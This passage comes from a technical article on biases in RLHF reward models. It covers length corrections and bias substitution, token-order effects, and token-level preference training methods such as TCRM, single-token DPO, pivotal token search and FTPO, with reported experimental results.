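Their proof constructs an example in which every response has three numerical features. In the terms used here, these are length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters to the user, but the reward model adds all three:

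reward = length + confidence + quality

The correction removes length, leaving confidence + quality. In the test set, the three features are unrelated, and removing length works exactly as intended.

In the next example, four policies produce responses whose features are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The policies differ only in how length correlates with the other features. In the last policy, longer responses tend to be better, so a reward for length also increases quality, and removing that reward gives up some of the improvement. With a KL penalty of β = 1, average quality reaches 1.5 with the original reward model but only 1.0 with the corrected one.

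In general, the correction subtracts the correlation between length and confidence, divided by β, from average confidence. The same rule applies to quality. The table gives the results for β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
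| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in every row, so any score calculated from them is also the same. The outcomes differ because the policies differ. Adding test responses or measuring more features doesn't help, because the test set would still contain no information about the policy.

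The team's definition of bias substitution covers any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease. In the third row, confidence falls, which most people would not describe as a bias moving elsewhere. If length and confidence had a correlation of −0.5, as they might if hedging made answers longer, confidence would rise by 0.5 instead.

The proof shows that a fixed test cannot guarantee success, but such a test may still be useful in practice. The proof also depends on the test responses differing from the policy's own. If the test responses come from the starting policy and β is known, developers can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely gives.

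### Evidence that would be enough

To tell the outcomes apart, Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing two policies, one trained with the original reward model and one with the corrected version. Best-of-N sampling can replace training. Developers should measure the change in true quality and in every other unwanted feature, including at least confidence and sycophancy. If quality improves and the other features stay the same, the correction has succeeded.

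The proof that these measurements are sufficient follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined. The measurements themselves are hard to make. The true quality of answers to open-ended questions is rarely known, and an LLM judge may share the reward model's bias toward confident answers. It is also impossible to list every feature that might change, so even a careful test can rule out bias substitution only among the features it measured.

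The team also recommends testing at least two starting policies from different model families and reporting how much the correction changes the spread of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the ranking stays the same but the KL penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the reward. The policy might then write shorter answers only because it has moved less from its starting point.

None of the 30 published methods in the team's survey comes with all the evidence needed:

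- Five had at least one result in which quality fell. For two of them, including the linear correction by Fein and colleagues, this result came from the team's own tests.
- Twelve improved a trained policy or its selected answers, but their developers did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen had no result that isolated the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

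None of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting policy, which was the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

### Corrections that improved policies

Some corrections have produced large gains. The table compares policies trained with and without a correction. *CROME* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) adds training pairs based on a language model's account of what makes an answer good. The figures for *CROME* and *RRM* come from the survey by Lamparth and colleagues.

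| Correction | Win rate without it | Win rate with it | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pairs (Kim and colleagues) | 19.0% | 37.2% | 45% shorter |
| Responses paired with other prompts (*RRM*) | 33.5% | 52.5% | Shorter |
| Response-conditioned training (Cai and colleagues) | 40.3% | 49.3% | 54% shorter |
| Added pairs based on quality criteria (*CROME*) | 52.4% | 59.9% | 4% shorter |

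The rows can't be compared with one another because their win rates are against different opponents. Three of the four rows use AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts an LLM judge's verdicts for differences in length. The fourth, from Cai and colleagues, uses an unadjusted win rate against the model before training, and the trained policy still won slightly less than half of the comparisons.

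Adjusting for length does not fully remove its effect. In one experiment, changing only how long a model was told to make its answers moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%. An error of that size could account for most of the gain from *CROME*, but not for the 18- and 19-point gains from rewritten pairs and *RRM*. The unadjusted win rate of the policy trained by Kim and colleagues also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, even though its answers were much shorter and LLM judges often favour long ones.

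Human judgments offer some support too. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small extra model to capture the effect of length, then discarded that model before training the policy. People preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and its answers were shorter.

These results don't rule out side effects such as a rise in confidence. But an uncorrected reward model has biases too, so a developer has to choose between those biases and the side effects of a correction. A correction that makes answers shorter and better overall can be worthwhile even if it makes them somewhat overconfident, as long as the developer measures the overconfidence and can correct it. In the GRPO experiment, the same policies looked unharmed on MMLU and much worse on TriviaQA, so relying on a single measure of quality is risky.

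## How does the order of tokens within a response affect the score?

A sequence effect is a change in a reward model's score caused by where something appears in a response instead of what it says. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together. One response opens with "No." and then explains how the medicines interact. Another gives the same explanation first and ends with "No." The two responses have the same words and length, so a length correction changes both scores by the same amount and leaves any difference between them unchanged.

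The scores can differ because the model processes text from left to right. In one response, "No" comes before the explanation, so how the model processes the explanation can depend on it. In the other, "No" comes after the explanation, just before the final position, which supplies the score.

Some sequence effects are justified. A mathematical proof with its steps shuffled is no longer a proof, and many readers want the conclusion first. A sequence effect is a bias only if the order makes no difference to the quality of the response.

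### Scores halfway through a response

Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, tested how useful the scores discarded by standard training are. Nikulkov trained reward models from seven instruction-tuned base models on 90% of Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. For each test pair, Nikulkov compared the two responses' scores at the end and at the midpoint, where the model has processed only the first half of each response.

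| Base model | Standard training, end | Standard training, midpoint | Coherent training, end | Coherent training, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 84.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 86.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 89.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 90.4% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% |
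| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 92.5% | 84.7% |

With standard training, the models picked the better response 84% to 94% of the time based on the score at the end of the response, but only 48% to 60% of the time based on the score at the midpoint. Standard training sets no target for the midpoint score, so the lower accuracy there doesn't mean that the first halves contain too little information.

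The "coherent" columns show Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM). Under TCRM, the score after each token should equal the expected final score, given the text so far. For example, if three quarters of the responses that share an opening finish with a score of 4 and the rest with a score of 0, the score at the end of that opening should be 3.

TCRM adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. Writing r_k for the score after token k and r_K for the final score, the terms for one response are

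lookahead = Σ (r_k − r_K)²

smoothness = Σ (r_(k−1) − r_k)²

and the full loss, with both terms summed over the chosen and rejected responses, is

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.01 × lookahead + 0.1 × smoothness

The lookahead term pulls every earlier score towards the final one. The model computes those earlier scores without access to the rest of the response, so it minimises squared error by outputting the average final score. In the example above, that average is 3.

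The smoothness term pulls each score towards the next one, because most tokens change the quality of a response very little. If it is applied backwards from the end, it also makes each score the expected final score. The second-to-last score becomes the expected value of the last, the one before it becomes the expected value of that, and so on. In both terms, training treats the later score as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one.

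The method needs no new labels. It raised midpoint accuracy to as much as 88.9% and left final accuracy almost unchanged, though the gains were smaller for the smallest models. The extra terms also need small weights. In a separate test with only the lookahead term, a weight of 0.01 gave 77.9% midpoint accuracy and 92.7% final accuracy, but a weight of 1 cut final accuracy to 72.8%.

Without either term, reward models trained with a DPO-style loss reached 74% to 80% accuracy at the midpoint. Their reward is a sum over tokens, so a partial sum is meaningful. But their final accuracy was only 78% to 84%.

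### What a token-by-token score shows

Subtracting each score from the next gives the contribution of a single token, and these contributions add up to the final score. Nikulkov plotted the scores for the faulty list of Fibonacci numbers, which has 10 in place of 8. With standard training, the score rose and fell with no clear pattern. With TCRM, it dropped sharply at the "10" and then partly recovered, because the later numbers were correct. Another response gave an eleventh number after the user had asked for ten, and the score fell there too.

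These contributions measure changes in the expected outcome, which depends on which model generates the rest of the response. A mistake should lower the expected outcome less if a strong model would correct it than if another model would build on it. TCRM learns to estimate the expected outcome using the continuations in its training data, so its estimates can be wrong for a new policy.

The scores also only approximate the expected final score. High scores partway through a response tended to underestimate the final score. The score also often jumped at the end-of-sequence token, which Nikulkov considers reasonable because an error or a correction could still appear at any point before that token.

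In reinforcement learning, a value function is a model that predicts the reward still to come. PPO normally trains one alongside the policy, separately from the reward model. Nikulkov used a single TCRM model as both the reward model and the value function, which reduced peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

### Training on the beginning of a response

If the first half of a response contains most of the useful information, a reward model should be able to learn from first halves alone. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shallow Preference Signals* by cutting every response in a dataset to its first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25%. They trained reward models on the shortened pairs, starting from Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, and tested them on RewardBench.

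| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Cutting responses in half barely reduced performance, and on the RLHFlow dataset it improved performance. The team calls this pattern "shallow preference signals". In its example, a user asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and the first sentence of each response already contains the right or wrong answer. The pattern also appears in the Stanford dataset, whose responses are Reddit comments written by people, so it isn't just a product of how language models write.

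Accuracy changed substantially within categories, though the totals don't show it. With only the first half of each Skywork response, accuracy fell from 81% to 73% on chat but rose from 70% to 78% on reasoning. With only the first half of each RLHFlow response, reasoning accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. The second halves seem unlikely to have been misleading enough to explain these gains. Chance variation between training runs may explain part of the change, or truncation may have removed a shortcut present in the full responses.

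The result also doesn't show that the early text indicates a response's quality. Cutting both responses to 50% of their length leaves the longer one longer, so a reward model can still learn to reward length. If different language models wrote the two responses, the reward model may also be able to tell them apart by each model's habitual opening phrases.

DPO also has its largest effect near the start of a response. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) compared three language models before and after DPO and found that DPO changed their next-token probabilities most at the first few positions. Later tokens are easier to predict from the text before them, so DPO has less room to change their probabilities.

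Shao and colleagues therefore multiplied each token's contribution by γᵗ, where t is the token's position and γ is slightly below 1. This improved on ordinary DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard, another test with an LLM judge. But the weights also limit the effect of length. With γ = 0.99, the token at position 100 counts for 37% as much as the first, and the one at position 300 for 5%, so a long ending adds little to the reward. Some of the improvement may come from this limit rather than from the importance of early tokens.

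The opening of a response can also be too short to help in training. Qi and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Skywork data, with responses either left whole or shortened. The model's length-controlled win rate was 21.5% before training. It was 24.9% after training on full responses, 25.2% with only the first halves, and 21.1% with only the first quarters.

### Why the two results are compatible

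Qi and colleagues' reward models could judge a response from its first half, while Nikulkov's standard models did little better than chance at the midpoint. The results differ because Qi and colleagues trained their models on responses cut in half. The midpoint of the full response was then the end of the training text, so the models learned to produce a score there. Nikulkov trained the standard models only on scores at the end of complete responses.

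*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard reward model on shortened responses from Anthropic's HH data, treating each as if it were complete. The model scored the opening of the chosen response higher than that of the rejected one in 57% of pairs when it saw 5 tokens, and in 60% when it saw 50. These figures are low, but Nikulkov's standard model reached only 72% on complete HH responses.

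A good response can also have a poor or uninformative opening. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 to judge the openings of responses. The verdicts agreed with the labels for the full responses less than 45% of the time when the openings were 5 tokens long, and less than 65% when they were 50 tokens long. A perfect reward model would therefore sometimes have to rank two openings in the opposite order from the complete responses.

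Two other papers report much closer agreement between partial and final scores:

- *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between a reward model's scores for the first 100 tokens and for the full response. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical.
- *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) split responses to 50 HH prompts into blocks of tokens. The correlation with the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third.

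Both correlations combine responses to different prompts, so they can be high even if the partial scores can't identify the better of two responses to the same prompt. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem.

### When the end matters more

The end of a response can be as informative as the beginning. In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) trained a reward model on HH and hid more and more of each test conversation, starting from the front. Accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the text was hidden and then fell sharply.

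Zang concludes that the model relies too much on late tokens and attributes this to the one-way attention of language models. But one-way attention only prevents a token from using later text, so the final position can still use everything before it. The hidden part also included the prompt, which is the same for both responses and can be long in HH, where many prompts contain earlier turns of a conversation. Another explanation is that the signs of a better response, such as a polite tone or a refusal, are spread throughout it, so either end is enough to identify it.

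In mathematics, the end of a response affects the score more than the beginning. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed parts of worked solutions and measured how much the scores changed. Removing the second half of the steps often changed the score more than removing the first half, and removing everything except the final answer changed it most.

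A large change in score may not change which solution ranks first, so the team also tested best-of-16 selection. Selection with complete solutions raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 64.4% to 66.5%. When the reward model received only the second half of each solution, accuracy was 65.5%, so about half of the gain remained.

### The order of answer options

Order in the prompt can also affect the score. Fein and colleagues tested this with questions that list four possible answers, using the same five reward models as in their length experiment. They placed the correct answer at each position in turn and checked whether each model still scored it highest. A model with no position bias would be equally accurate at every position.

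In the multiple-choice version, the prompt labels the options A to D, and a response has the form "The answer is B", followed by the text of that option. In the free-text version, the prompt lists the options in a sentence, and the response is just the answer. The table shows, in percentage points, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions for multiple choice and the gap in accuracy between the first and last positions for free text.

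| Reward model | Multiple choice, GSM8K | Multiple choice, MMLU | Free text, GSM8K | Free text, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |

DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first option over the last. The newer models were much more consistent on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, than on GSM8K, which requires calculation. They may rely on position mainly when they can't work out the answer.

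Fein and colleagues also used their linear correction to remove directions associated with position. It reduced DeBERTa's spread on multiple-choice GSM8K from 27.7 to 4.3 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it reduced the gap on free-text GSM8K only from 24.3 to 19.1 points and did not improve the multiple-choice spread.

### A sentence at the start

A few words at the start of a response can also change its score. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements of identity, such as "I am a woman.", to the beginning of responses. Their main example is a reward model based on Llama 2 7B and trained on comments from Reddit's legal advice forum, using upvotes to measure preference. Without the added statements, it was about 79% accurate.

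The team first compared each response with a copy that had the extra sentence. They then added the sentence to only the better or only the worse of two different responses and measured the change in accuracy.

| Added sentence | Wins against the same response without it | Accuracy change when added to the better response | Accuracy change when added to the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | 98.8% | +9.0 points | −18.0 points |
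| "I am a man." | 93.0% | +1.6 points | −3.7 points |
| "I am black." | 99.4% | +8.0 points | −15.2 points |
| "I am hispanic." | 94.7% | +7.3 points | −11.6 points |
| "I am white." | 90.6% | +0.8 points | −4.7 points |

Even a tiny bonus decides a comparison between two otherwise identical copies, so the win rates look more alarming than the changes in accuracy, which give a better idea of the bonus's size. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse response reversed many correct choices, but the model still picked the better response about 61% of the time.

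The preference appears to come mainly from the training data. Before preference training, the seven base models Kumar and colleagues tested favoured different groups. After training on Reddit data, they all favoured "I am a woman." over "I am a man." and over no added sentence. Models trained on HH, where language models wrote the responses, favoured responses with no added sentence.

These reward models take both responses in one input, then take them again in the opposite order, and the higher-scoring order determines the winner. A standard reward model scores each response separately, so the size of the effect may differ.

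To reduce the bias, the team made three copies of every training pair, added randomly chosen identity sentences to the responses and kept the original labels. The sentences then had much less effect on accuracy, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Training with sentences about race also reduced the effect of sentences about gender, and vice versa, but by less than training with the matching sentences.

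The experiment can't separate the effect of the sentence's position from that of its content, because the team never moved the sentence to the end of the response. The same is true of a test by Fein and colleagues, in which correct answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models, but it might have lowered accuracy as much at the end of the answers.

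### What changes with one-token responses

A one-token response has no opening sentence and no early or late text, so comparing one-token responses removes any effect of token order on the score.

Order outside the response still matters, even when each answer is a single token. A reward model can favour the first or last option listed in the prompt, and the order in which an annotator or LLM judge saw two answers can affect the label.

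One-token responses also remove most of the information in an ordinary response, including explanations, evidence, qualifications and corrections. Nikulkov scored several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" with a TCRM model based on Qwen3 32B:

- "Rome" received the highest final score.
- "It is Rome" started with a lower score, which rose sharply when "Rome" appeared.
- "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" lost some of its score after "Rome" and then partly recovered.
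- "Rome, GA", which is a city in the US state of Georgia, and "Rome, also known as The City of Love" both lost score because of their endings.

A test with one-token responses would include only the first of these answers. It could show that the reward model scores "Rome" above "Milan", but not whether the model lowers the score when "GA" makes the answer wrong. In mathematics, a bare answer also leaves out the working. Xu and colleagues found that removing the working changed scores more than any other cut, so a reward model's scores for bare answers may be a poor guide to its scores for full solutions.

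A token's score depends on whether the response ends there. The score often jumps at the end-of-sequence token, so "Rome" as a complete answer can score differently from "Rome" as the first word of a longer one. A reward model may therefore score one token above another when each is a complete answer, but below it when each is the start of a longer answer.

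## How is preference data about single tokens made and trained on?

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist criticised OpenAI's summarization project for collecting judgments about whole summaries when many of the faults lay in single tokens. Suppose a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada". A reader can tell that " Canada" should be less likely after "Paris, the capital of", but a label that rejects the whole passage doesn't record where the mistake is. The reward model has to infer the location from many such labels, and reinforcement learning has to turn the resulting score back into token probabilities. nostalgebraist suggested that annotators select the bad tokens directly, or steer the model while it writes. Developers could then raise the probability of tokens marked good and lower the probability of those marked bad.

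One commenter replied that developers would still need a learned model to turn people's judgments into training targets, which would make the proposal OpenAI's method with a horizon of one, where each token is trained only on its own immediate reward. nostalgebraist agreed that this would describe some versions, with the annotations as the reward and a KL penalty. But shortening the horizon would not be enough, because OpenAI's reward arrives only at the end of a summary, so training with a horizon of one would change only the policy's last token. nostalgebraist also conceded that the proposal leaves the choice of loss open, and that OpenAI's approach makes sense if people can't judge quality token by token.

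### Can people point to the token?

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers to mark spans of irrelevant or repetitive text and false or unverifiable claims in answers to factual questions, and to identify missing information. Two workers independently marked each of 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained a false claim and which part of a sentence was irrelevant. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on labels for sentences and parts of sentences. Missing information has no location in the text, so they kept one label for the whole answer.

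Workers took about six minutes per question, and were paid $1.65, whether they marked the errors in one answer or compared four answers. They agreed with one another more often about each kind of error than about which answer was better.

A separate experiment on toxic language shows the benefit of rewarding each sentence instead of the whole text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an existing toxicity detector as the reward, applied either once at the end of the text or after every sentence. Each sentence's reward was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity score. These rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, so only their placement differs. The average toxicity of the worst of four samples was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward at the end and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. Rewarding each sentence requires more calls to the detector,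 and the texts were at most 48 tokens long.

Annotators can also correct a response instead of marking it. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, took the rejected responses from an existing dataset and had the language model Claude 2 improve them with as few changes as possible. In one example, the edit replaces "iron" with "aluminum" in a list of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. The changed tokens mark the errors in the original response.

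A policy trained on the edited pairs won 51.2% of comparisons with a reference model, while one trained on the original pairs won 46.5%. Giving every token a separate reward raised the win rate only to 51.6%, an increase well within the 1.8-point margin of error. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the edited pairs.

Even an obvious error can be hard to assign to one token. If a user asks for the capital of Canada and the response is "Paris, the capital of Canada", the mistake is "Paris", and " Canada" only completes the false statement. A single-token pair removes this ambiguity by comparing two tokens that follow the same text.

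### What DPO does with a single-token pair

Let c be the shared text after the prompt, a the chosen token and b the rejected one. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so

log π(c, a) = log π(c) + log π(a | c)

The same holds for b and for the starting model π₀. Substituting these sums into the DPO loss puts β log [π(c)/π₀(c)] on both sides of the subtraction, where it cancels. What remains is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(a | c)/π₀(a | c)] − β log [π(b | c)/π₀(b | c)] )

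Only the two tokens' probabilities remain in the loss. Suppose the starting model gives "56" a probability of 30% and "54" a probability of 20% after "7 × 8 =", and training raises "56" to 60% and lowers "54" to 10%. The odds of "56" against "54" rise from 1.5 to 6, a factor of 4. At β = 0.5, the difference inside σ is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

Length can't affect this comparison because both sides have the same number of tokens. If c has 40 tokens, each side has 41, so a reward that adds 0.1 points per token gives both sides 4.1 points and the bonus cancels. Length can affect the comparison between a response and its edited version when the edit changes the number of tokens. Xu and colleagues average the rewards of a response's tokens. If 45 unchanged tokens have a reward of 1 each, they contribute 45/50 = 0.90 to a 50-token original but only 45/60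 = 0.75 to a 60-token edit, so the improved version is 0.15 points behind before the changed tokens are counted.

Training on single-token pairs can change how long a policy's answers are, even though the two options in each pair are the same length. "Alternatively" often begins a new attempt at a problem, while "Therefore" often leads to a conclusion, so a dataset that usually prefers tokens like "Alternatively" could teach the policy to write more.

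The cancellation also covers only the text before the first difference. If two responses differ in one token and then continue identically, the later tokens follow different text on each side, so their probabilities can differ and they remain in the loss. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in structured records extracted from documents, where the right and wrong versions may differ in only one label. It argues that much of the training signal in ordinary DPO goes to brackets, field names and other formatting.

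### The chosen token can become less likely

The loss depends only on the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. In the example above, training could instead have moved "56" to 6% and "54" to 1%, leaving 93% for other tokens. The odds would again be 6 to 1 and the loss 0.41, but the model would usually write neither.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this happens in practice. Each of their prompts contains a statement, and the model must say in one token whether it agrees. They fine-tuned three language models on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt with one preference pair. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts.

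| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | "Yes" and "yes" with a leading space |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 99% → 77% | "Yes" and "yes" with a leading space |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
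| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | "yes", and "Yes" with a leading space |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |

Some of these losses are harmless because the answer keeps its meaning, as when "Yes" loses probability to the same word with a leading space. But training the models to prefer "No" to "Never" made the opposite answer, "Yes", more likely.

A language model summarises the text so far in a vector, h, and has another vector, W, for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product W · h is the token's logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. To widen the gap between tokens a and b, training moves h in the direction W(a) − W(b), which also changes the logit of every other token whose vector points partly the same way.

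In a simplified example, each token has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis: "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). Then W(No) − W(Never) = (1, −1). Adding this difference to h changes the logit of "Never" by −3, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +1. "No" gains two points on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most. This happens because "No" is less negative than "Never", so the step that separates them also points towards agreement.

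Training also changes the tokens' own lists, which this example leaves out. Razin and colleagues analyze both effects and conclude that the problem is worst when the chosen and rejected responses have similar internal representations. Single-token pairs avoid differences in length, but pairs of near-synonyms are the most likely to cause this problem. It also affects longer responses. When the team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because many of the pairs contrasted two similar refusals. Removing the most similar pairs largely prevented the fall.

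Fodeh and colleagues keep such pairs and add a loss term that raises the probability of correct tokens the model is unsure about. Their full method, which combines this loss with pairs designed around the model's typical confusions, improved labels and links extracted from scientific text by about 12% relative to supervised fine-tuning.

### Pivotal token search

Microsoft's Phi-4 developers did not ask anyone which token was better. As described earlier, they looked for tokens that sharply change the chance of a correct final answer. Their method, pivotal token search, works as follows:

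1. Choose questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks with tests. Keep those that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, since very easy and very hard questions rarely contain pivotal tokens.
2. Generate a response, then estimate the chance of success at its start and end. To estimate the chance at any point, let the model complete the response many times from there and count the correct answers.
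3. Split the response in two and estimate the chance of success at the split. The split falls at the midpoint of the cumulative log-probability instead of the middle token, so stretches of predictable text don't use up many splits.
4. If the chance changes by less than a threshold across one part, stop searching there. Otherwise split that part again, until only a single token remains.
5. If that token changes the chance by at least the threshold, use the prompt and all the text before it as the new prompt. Pair a next token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it. The completions from step 2 already supply candidates.

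The report's worked example used a threshold of 20 percentage points. In this solution to a problem about cubic equations, the word "negative" raised GPT-4o's chance of success from 42% to 93%. A few tokens later, an opening bracket with the letter "a" lowered it from 95% to 71%. The model still reached the right answer, so ordinary DPO could use the whole response as the chosen one and would then reinforce both tokens. It would reinforce the harmful token strongly because GPT-4o had given it a probability of only 12%.

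Splitting the response saves computation. If a 512-token response has one pivotal token and each split halves the number of tokens, the search needs about ten estimates instead of more than 500. But it can miss pivotal tokens whose effects mostly cancel. If one token raises the chance of success from 40% to 90% and another in the same part lowers it to 50%, the overall change is only 10 points and the search stops splitting that part.

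Each estimate also has sampling error. With N completions and a true success rate p, the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/N]. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is √2 times larger when both rates are about p. The table shows both errors for p = 50%, where they are largest.

| Completions per point | 95% margin for one estimate | 95% margin for a change | Chance that a token with no effect appears to shift success by 20 points or more |
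|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | ±28 points | about 20% |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points | about 0.6% |
| 529 | ±4 points | ±6 points | almost zero |

With 100 completions, a measured change of 20 points could easily reflect a true change of 8 or 30. The search also keeps only tokens with a large measured change, so it will overestimate their effects on average. The GPT-4o example used 529 completions per point, which makes its large changes reliable.

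Phi-4's developers made about 250,000 pairs for the first round of DPO, of which 133,000 came from multiple-choice questions, 77,000 from mathematics and 38,000 from code. The second round used about 850,000 pairs of full-length responses labelled by GPT-4o. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* gives scores for each round separately and for both together.

| Test | Before DPO | Single-token pairs only | Full-length pairs only | Both |
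|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Training on single-token pairs gave better results on mathematics and reading comprehension, while training on full-length pairs gave better results on the test that uses an LLM judge. The two sets of pairs also differ in their questions, size and source of labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using single tokens. It does show that a model can improve considerably from preferences about single tokens rather than whole responses.

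### Final Token Preference Optimization

Some tokens are unwanted only because language models use them too often. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) studied such words and phrases in fiction and found that Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers do. The name would be fine in any one story, so an annotator who read a single response would have no reason to mark it.

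The team had each model write 2,000 stories and compared its word frequencies with those of human writing to compile a list of banned patterns. The model then wrote again while a program checked for these patterns. Whenever one appeared, the program went back to the pattern's first token and tried another. Each of these events became training data, with the text before the pattern as the prompt, the pattern's first token as the rejected token, and the other plausible tokens at that point as the chosen ones. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the chosen ones "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

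Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains on these examples with a loss that has three parts. For each chosen token, let Δ be its logit minus the rejected token's logit, and let m be the lead that it should reach, which is 2 by default. The first part is a weighted average over the chosen tokens:

preference loss = Σ w log(1 + exp(m − Δ)) / Σ w

The weight w is (m − Δ)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 2, one chosen token trails the rejected token by 3 points, and another leads it by 1. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, their penalties are about 5.0 and 1.3, and the weighted average penalty is about 3.8. Once the second token leads by 2 points, its weight is zero and it no longer counts toward the average. This part of the training stops when every chosen token leads by at least 2 points.

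The other two parts keep the model close to its starting point. One penalises squared changes in the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens, but ignores changes smaller than 0.5. The other penalises any change in the logits of the rest of the vocabulary and has eight times the weight in the team's Gemma configuration. This second penalty addresses the weakness of DPO described above, since probability can no longer move freely to tokens outside the pair.

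The team also trained Gemma 3 12B with ordinary DPO on the same final-token data. The table shows results for lists of 2,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100, and the diversity measure compares the range of vocabulary with the original model's.

| Training | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Diversity | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 88.8% |
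| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 87.6% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 84.7% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 86.4% |

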